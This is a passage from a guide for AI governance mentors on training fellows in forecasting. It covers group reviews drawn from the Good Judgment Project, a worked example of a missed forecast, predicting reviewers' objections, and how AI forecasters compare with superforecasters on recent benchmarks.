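Mentors in AI governance have published little about using such exercises. According to MATS's *AI Futures Project*, a group that includes several of the forecasters behind the AI 2027 scenario gives its fellows more than two hours of one-to-one meetings a week. The group looks first for strong reasoning and writing, and treats background knowledge as optional. For its winter 2026 cohort, MATS described weekly meetings and contact on Slack between them. At two hours of meetings a week, the six reviews in the plan would take less than a fifth of the meeting time. No AI governance fellowship appears to have published its fellows' forecasting scores, or compared fellows who kept a log with fellows who didn't.

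### Reviewing forecasts as a group

The evidence for group review comes from the Good Judgment Project. In *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) randomly assigned volunteers to work alone or in online teams of up to 25 members in the first year and up to 15 in the second. The table gives the scores of people who had also received probability training, on the original, doubled Brier scale.

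| When people made the forecast | Year 1, alone | Year 1, in a team | Year 2, alone | Year 2, in a team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question's first week | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| Middle two weeks | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| Last week | 0.29 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.16 |

Team members were more accurate throughout, and their lead grew from 5–12% in the first week to about a third in the last. Discussion probably helps most once there is news to share. A review should therefore spend most of its time on questions that are still open, because fellows can still act on what they hear.

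In the first year, another group worked alone but could see the spread of other people's forecasts. They did better than people who saw no one else's forecasts, but worse than people in teams. Sharing reasons as well as numbers seems to have helped more than sharing numbers alone.

Teams also received extra training in keeping standards of evidence high, explaining a forecast and criticising one constructively, so the experiment doesn't show that a group does better without being taught how to work together. A mentor could spend the first ten minutes of the first review teaching these skills. Members who commented more were somewhat more accurate, with correlations of about 0.2, but this may be because keen forecasters both comment more and forecast better.

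In the second year, untrained people working alone did much worse than everyone else, so either training or working in a team seems to have been enough to prevent the worst results. A mentor with only one fellow can still get much of the benefit through the hour of instruction.

A cohort of four could run a 45-minute review like this:

1. Before the meeting, everyone writes a probability for the same two open questions without seeing anybody else's. The tournament didn't test this step, but it stops people from copying the most confident person in the room.
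2. The two people furthest apart explain their reasons first.
3. Everyone revises privately, and the group logs its median.
4. The last 15 minutes go to one settled forecast.

The mentor should forecast too. At a panel in June, Philip Tetlock, who led the research on superforecasters, said that eminent people avoid numbers because the best they can do is tie, and more often they risk losing status (Harvard Kennedy School, 2026). A mentor who asks fellows for probabilities but never offers any teaches them that giving numbers is a risk to their status.

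The Good Judgment Project reported each team's score as a median instead of a mean to encourage harmony, since one bad forecaster has little effect on a median. A mentor can likewise show the cohort its median score and give each fellow their own score in private.

### A forecast that missed

Suppose a fellow called Hana gave an 85% chance that a parliamentary committee would vote on an AI reporting bill by the end of March. The chair had announced a vote for 24 March, then fell ill and postponed it. Hana's forecast scores 0.72.

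The mentor opens the log before discussing what happened. The only reason recorded for the forecast is that the chair had set a date. The mentor asks how often this committee votes in the month it has announced, and Hana finds that it did so for 14 of the last 20 votes. The base rate was therefore 70%, and nothing in the entry justified a higher forecast.

With a forecast of 70%, Hana would have scored 0.49, so 0.23 of the penalty came from skipping the base rate and the rest was bad luck. Even 0.23 overstates the mistake, because being 15 percentage points too high adds only 0.15², or about 0.02, to the penalty on average, roughly a tenth of what it added here. If the vote had gone ahead, the same faulty reasoning would have given Hana a better score at 85% than a forecast of 70%, so the group should sometimes review a randomly chosen success.

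When there is no base rate to look up, the mentor can show the facts in the entry to a colleague who doesn't know the outcome. If the colleague also says 85%, bad luck becomes the more likely explanation, though the colleague may share the forecaster's blind spot.

Hana objects that the vote would have happened if the chair had been well, and that it will happen in April anyway. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) describes both as classic defences: the event almost happened, or it will happen eventually. Either may be true, but the 70% already allowed for the chance that the chair would fall ill, so the first defence doesn't change how the forecast is scored. The second is a new forecast, so the mentor asks Hana to log it, and she writes 65% by 30 April.

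The conversation should lead to one change. Hana has two other open forecasts that rely on an announced date. She looks up how often such dates slip and lowers both forecasts.

The mentor also asks which open forecasts haven't changed since the last review. Tetlock and colleagues found that forecasters underreacted to news more than they overreacted. *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015), which covers 743 participants in the same tournament, found that people who deliberated longer and updated more often were more accurate. This is a correlation, so making a fellow update every day wouldn't necessarily help.

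### Predicting objections

Event forecasts don't test whether a fellow can spot a bad argument or a missing option, but a low-effort exercise comes closer to testing this. Before sending a draft, the fellow lists the objections the mentor is likely to raise, with a probability for each. The mentor comments on the draft without seeing the list, and then they compare the list with the comments.

Suppose Hana's draft recommends a law that makes AI developers report serious incidents.

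| Objection Hana expects | Probability | Did the mentor raise it? | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small firms can't afford to comply | 80% | Yes | 0.04 |
| The memo is too long | 70% | Yes | 0.09 |
| It doesn't say who will enforce the law | 60% | No | 0.36 |
| It exaggerates how common incidents are | 40% | Yes | 0.36 |

The average is 0.21. The most useful result, which the table omits, is that Hana didn't foresee the mentor's main objection, that product-safety law already lets the ministry demand such reports. The mentor should therefore keep a separate count of serious objections the fellow didn't foresee, and see whether it falls from one draft to the next.

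Hana also expected the objection about small firms and sent the draft anyway. Any answer she has to it belongs in the memo, and if she has none, she could have fixed the problem without the mentor's help.

The exercise gives feedback within days, but fellows may learn only their mentor's tastes, so someone else should review at least one of the three drafts. Reviewers can be wrong, so a fellow should be free to predict an objection and reject it.

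### Predicting an official's response

Before sending a brief to an official, the fellow can similarly divide 100% among the possible responses over the next two weeks. Hana might give 55% to no visible response, 20% to a question about cost, 15% to a request for a meeting and 10% to the official passing the brief to a colleague. She also writes down the first question she expects. If she expects a question about cost and the brief doesn't answer it, she should add the answer before sending the brief.

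If no official is available, a former official can play the part, although someone who has agreed to read a brief will read it more closely than a busy official would. An enthusiastic response doesn't prove that the advice was good, because officials tend to like a brief that recommends what they already want to do.

### Forecasting a past episode

A fellow will see very few policies go from proposal to result in twelve weeks. Old episodes provide more. The mentor picks one the fellow doesn't know well, such as the American dispute over exports of encryption software in the 1990s, and collects testimony, letters and press reports from before a cut-off date. The fellow then does three things:

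1. Forecast what the government will do within a year, and give reasons.
2. Read a second batch of documents from a few months later, and update.
3. Write half a page on what they would have recommended at the time, before learning the outcome.

On the Harvard panel, Tetlock said that people are often bad at predicting events but very confident in the explanations they construct afterwards. A fellow who gave the outcome a 30% chance beforehand will find it harder to believe that it was inevitable.

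The mentor should include episodes in which little happened, or fellows will learn to expect dramatic outcomes. Fellows should work without an AI model, because its answers may draw on the actual outcome. The exercise can't show whether a fellow's own recommendation would have worked better.

### What would reverse the recommendation

The final memo should give probabilities for the few assumptions its recommendation depends on, and say what evidence would reverse it. Suppose Hana's reporting law will work only if the regulator hires enough staff in time (she estimates 75%) and most large developers then comply (80%). By her estimates, the law has a 0.75 × 0.80 = 60% chance of working.

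Say the law is worth 10 if it works and 1 if it doesn't, while a voluntary code is worth 5. With a 60% chance of working, the law has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 1 = 6.4, so Hana recommends it. The two options would be equally good if the law's chance of working were 4/9, or about 44%.

Hana can now say what would change her mind. If a budget cut lowered the chance of adequate staffing below about 56%, the law's chance of working would fall below 44% and she would recommend the voluntary code. Readers know what news to watch for, and a critic can dispute the 75% directly instead of arguing about the law in general. The values of 10, 5 and 1 are rough judgments, so Hana should also test others. If the voluntary code were worth 7, it would already be the better choice.

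### How good AI forecasters are

An AI system can now forecast all of a fellow's logged questions in minutes, and its forecasts will probably be better than the fellow's. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Harford's *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (2026) gives scores on the benchmark's index, where a perfect forecaster gets 100 and one who always says 50% gets 50. The last column converts these scores to Brier scores.

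| Forecaster | ForecastBench index | Equivalent Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 68.9 | 0.097 |
| Best specialised AI system | 68.8 | 0.097 |
| Ordinary people | 62.8 | 0.138 |
| AI models without special tuning | just over 61 | about 0.15 |

The superforecasters' answers date from 2024 and the AI systems answered different questions, so the institute has to adjust for the difference statistically. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (2026) also objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone, although teams do better, and seldom updated their predictions. Good Judgment has a stake in the comparison because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but experiments from its own project support the point about teams.

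Dominus (2026) notes in *The Copier Line* that ForecastBench shows forecasters the current market price on questions drawn from prediction platforms. None of the 527 human and AI forecasters it had tested by 11 August had demonstrably beaten that price. Superforecasters and the best AI systems might therefore score alike on these questions partly because both stay close to the market price.

Another competition avoids some of these problems. Metaculus pits ten of its best human forecasters, its Pros, against a team of the ten best AI systems on the same new questions. In the spring round, the Pros could discuss their forecasts. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the Pros won the summer round by 0.26 points a question, far too little to rule out chance. A year earlier they had led by 20 points. The score compares the probabilities each side gave to the correct answer.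 If the Pros gave it 60%, a 20-point lead means the AI team gave it about 49%, and a 0.26-point lead means the AI team gave it 59.8%. Four of the ten Pros still beat every individual AI system.

Some forecasters have changed their minds about how well language models can forecast. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) thinks the models are now close to the best people on social and political questions. A year earlier, de Neufville had argued that they couldn't compete. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company, but tournament results support the new view. In August, AI systems held five of the top ten places in a public Metaculus tournament, including first.

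On clear questions that settle within months, the best AI systems are about as good as the best people. Policy advice often needs other kinds of forecast. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that about a year earlier AI models had done significantly worse on conditional forecasts than on ordinary ones. Researchers expected that the models had since improved, but still thought they were worse than top superforecasters. Forecasting a policy's effects is harder still, and the skill is difficult to test. The Forecasting Research Institute is testing it with a strategy game, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what difference it makes.

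Both human and AI forecasters are also weak at predicting AI progress. In the summer of 2026, top forecasters of both kinds gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of mathematics' Millennium Problems that year, and it did. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that superforecasters had underestimated AI progress more than AI experts had, although the experts had underestimated it too. A fellow working on AI capabilities shouldn't treat forecasts from either superforecasters or AI systems as definitive.

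### Whether to train people at all

On the Harvard panel, Tetlock said he found it strange to spend so much time improving human probability judgment, the work that made him famous, when AI might soon come very close to the best humans or surpass them.

Ezra Karger, research director at the Forecasting Research Institute, replied that the field should concentrate on being useful. He said researchers often start from the academic literature, when they should start from questions policymakers care about and ask how forecasting could help answer them. Juliette Kayyem, a former homeland security official, wanted predictive tools to help her up to the point of decision, and a human to exercise judgment and take responsibility from there.

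Tetlock's doubt is a strong argument against spending months training fellows to supply probabilities. An organisation that wants an accurate probability that a bill will pass can get one more cheaply from an AI system. His doubt is a weaker argument against 26 hours of practice meant to improve advice. But Karger and Kayyem don't show that forecasting practice teaches people to choose useful questions or make good decisions.

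Karger's reply does suggest a change to the plan. Once a fortnight, the fellow could ask an official or a legislator's assistant which uncertainty, if resolved, would change a decision they have to make, and log a question about it. De Neufville similarly argues that a single probability is little use to decision makers, who need to know why something is likely and what would make it more or less so. The fellow can practise explaining both to a minister, no matter who supplied the probability.

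### Letting the fellow think first

Harford compares handing a forecast to an AI system with asking one to write an essay. The result may be excellent, but the person who asked for it misses the thinking that goes into drafting and redrafting. He also cites Tetlock, Mellers and Arkes, who found that taking part in forecasting tournaments tends to reduce political polarisation. People who only read an AI's forecast may not get that benefit.

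The simplest protection is for the fellow to write a probability and reasons in the log before opening the AI system. The system can then help in several ways.

As a critic, the AI system can look for a better comparison class, an outdated fact or the best argument for the opposite answer. The fellow then logs a second probability next to the first. Comparing the two sets at the end of the fellowship shows whether the revisions helped, although 35 questions will reveal only a large difference. The fellow should check any new fact before using it, because AI forecasters, like people, are sometimes too confident in their reasoning or apply probability incorrectly.

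An AI system can also test the wording of questions. The fellow drafts a question and its resolution rules, then asks the system for three possible outcomes that the rules wouldn't settle. If the system writes the questions from scratch, the fellow gets no practice working out which uncertainties matter.

The AI system's probability can also serve as a benchmark. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) has a good layout for this. It puts forecasts from experts, the Metaculus community and three AI companies side by side, along with the AI systems' reasons. The fellow should find out whether the AI system has seen a market price. If it has, its agreement with the market is little independent evidence. Good Judgment notes that one older model's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices it was shown.

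Losing to the benchmark is normal and is weak evidence about a fellow's promise as an adviser. A mentor can focus discussion on questions where the fellow's forecast and the AI system's differ by 20 points or more. The fellow should explain the gap before the question resolves, because knowing the outcome makes an explanation too easy to find.

If the fellow's first entries start to resemble the AI system's answers in wording and numbers, the fellow is probably consulting the system before making a forecast. At the next review, the mentor can ask the fellow to make one forecast aloud, without a screen.

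### Ways to misuse the tools

A dozen questions are too few for a mentor to rank fellows against each other. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) shows how much can depend on one result. Over 16 races, the superforecasters scored 0.086 and the prediction market Polymarket scored 0.101 (lower is better), assuming that the Democrat won in Alaska, which was still counting votes. About 40% of that gap came from Iowa, where the superforecasters gave the Democrat a 52% chance, the market gave him 43%, and he won. If he had lost, their lead would have shrunk from 0.015 to about 0.004. Another third of the gap came from Ohio and Michigan, where the superforecasters were also more confident in Democrats who won, so much of their lead came from one party doing well that night. A mentor who will later write references should promise at the start to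 leave the scores out of them, which also gives fellows less reason to choose easy questions.

Mentors, like directors, can encourage hedging if they question only the confident predictions that turn out wrong. A mentor should ask just as often why a mentee wasn't more confident in a prediction that turned out right.

Scoring can also distort the choice of project. A fellow who enjoys the log may, for example, switch to studying which bills will pass instead of how courts should divide liability between a model's developer and its user. The fellow should agree on the research topic with the mentor before writing any forecasts about it. If the topic yields only one or two questions that can resolve in time, the fellow can fill the rest of the log with questions on other topics.

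A good record in one subject can also give a fellow, or a mentor, too much authority in another. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) argues that people who predicted AI's technical progress well have done worse on politics, geopolitics and culture, which increasingly shape how AI develops. Its main example is *What 2026 Looks Like*, an essay by Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project. The essay's technical predictions mostly held up, but its political ones mostly didn't. One essay can't prove a general rule, but a fellow who is good at predicting benchmark scores should still start from base rates when predicting what Congress will do.

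The most common problem is that forecasting takes too much time. A fellow can always do more research on a forecast, and it is more pleasant than rewriting a weak section of a memo. If the fellow spends more than 90 minutes on the log in a week, they should make fewer forecasts the following week instead of working faster on the same number.

### When to stop

The mentor and fellow should agree at the start on what would make them drop each part.

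- Calibration quizzes: stop after the repeat session. If the fellow's confidence has fallen equally on easy and hard questions, more quizzes will probably make the fellow more timid.
- Logged forecasts: at the week 6 review, look for one draft, plan or meeting that a forecast changed. If there isn't one, cut back to a single forecast a week, about something the memo depends on.
- Predicting objections: stop once two drafts in a row bring no serious surprises, or switch to a tougher reviewer.
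- Group review: stop if the same person's number wins every discussion, and have fellows exchange written reasons instead.
- Everything except the probabilities in the memo: stop if the project is in danger of not being finished.

After the fellowship, most people won't keep making three or four forecasts a week, and few need to. A fellow who becomes an adviser could log only the forecasts that a recommendation depends on, perhaps one or two a month, and set a reminder for the day each one resolves.
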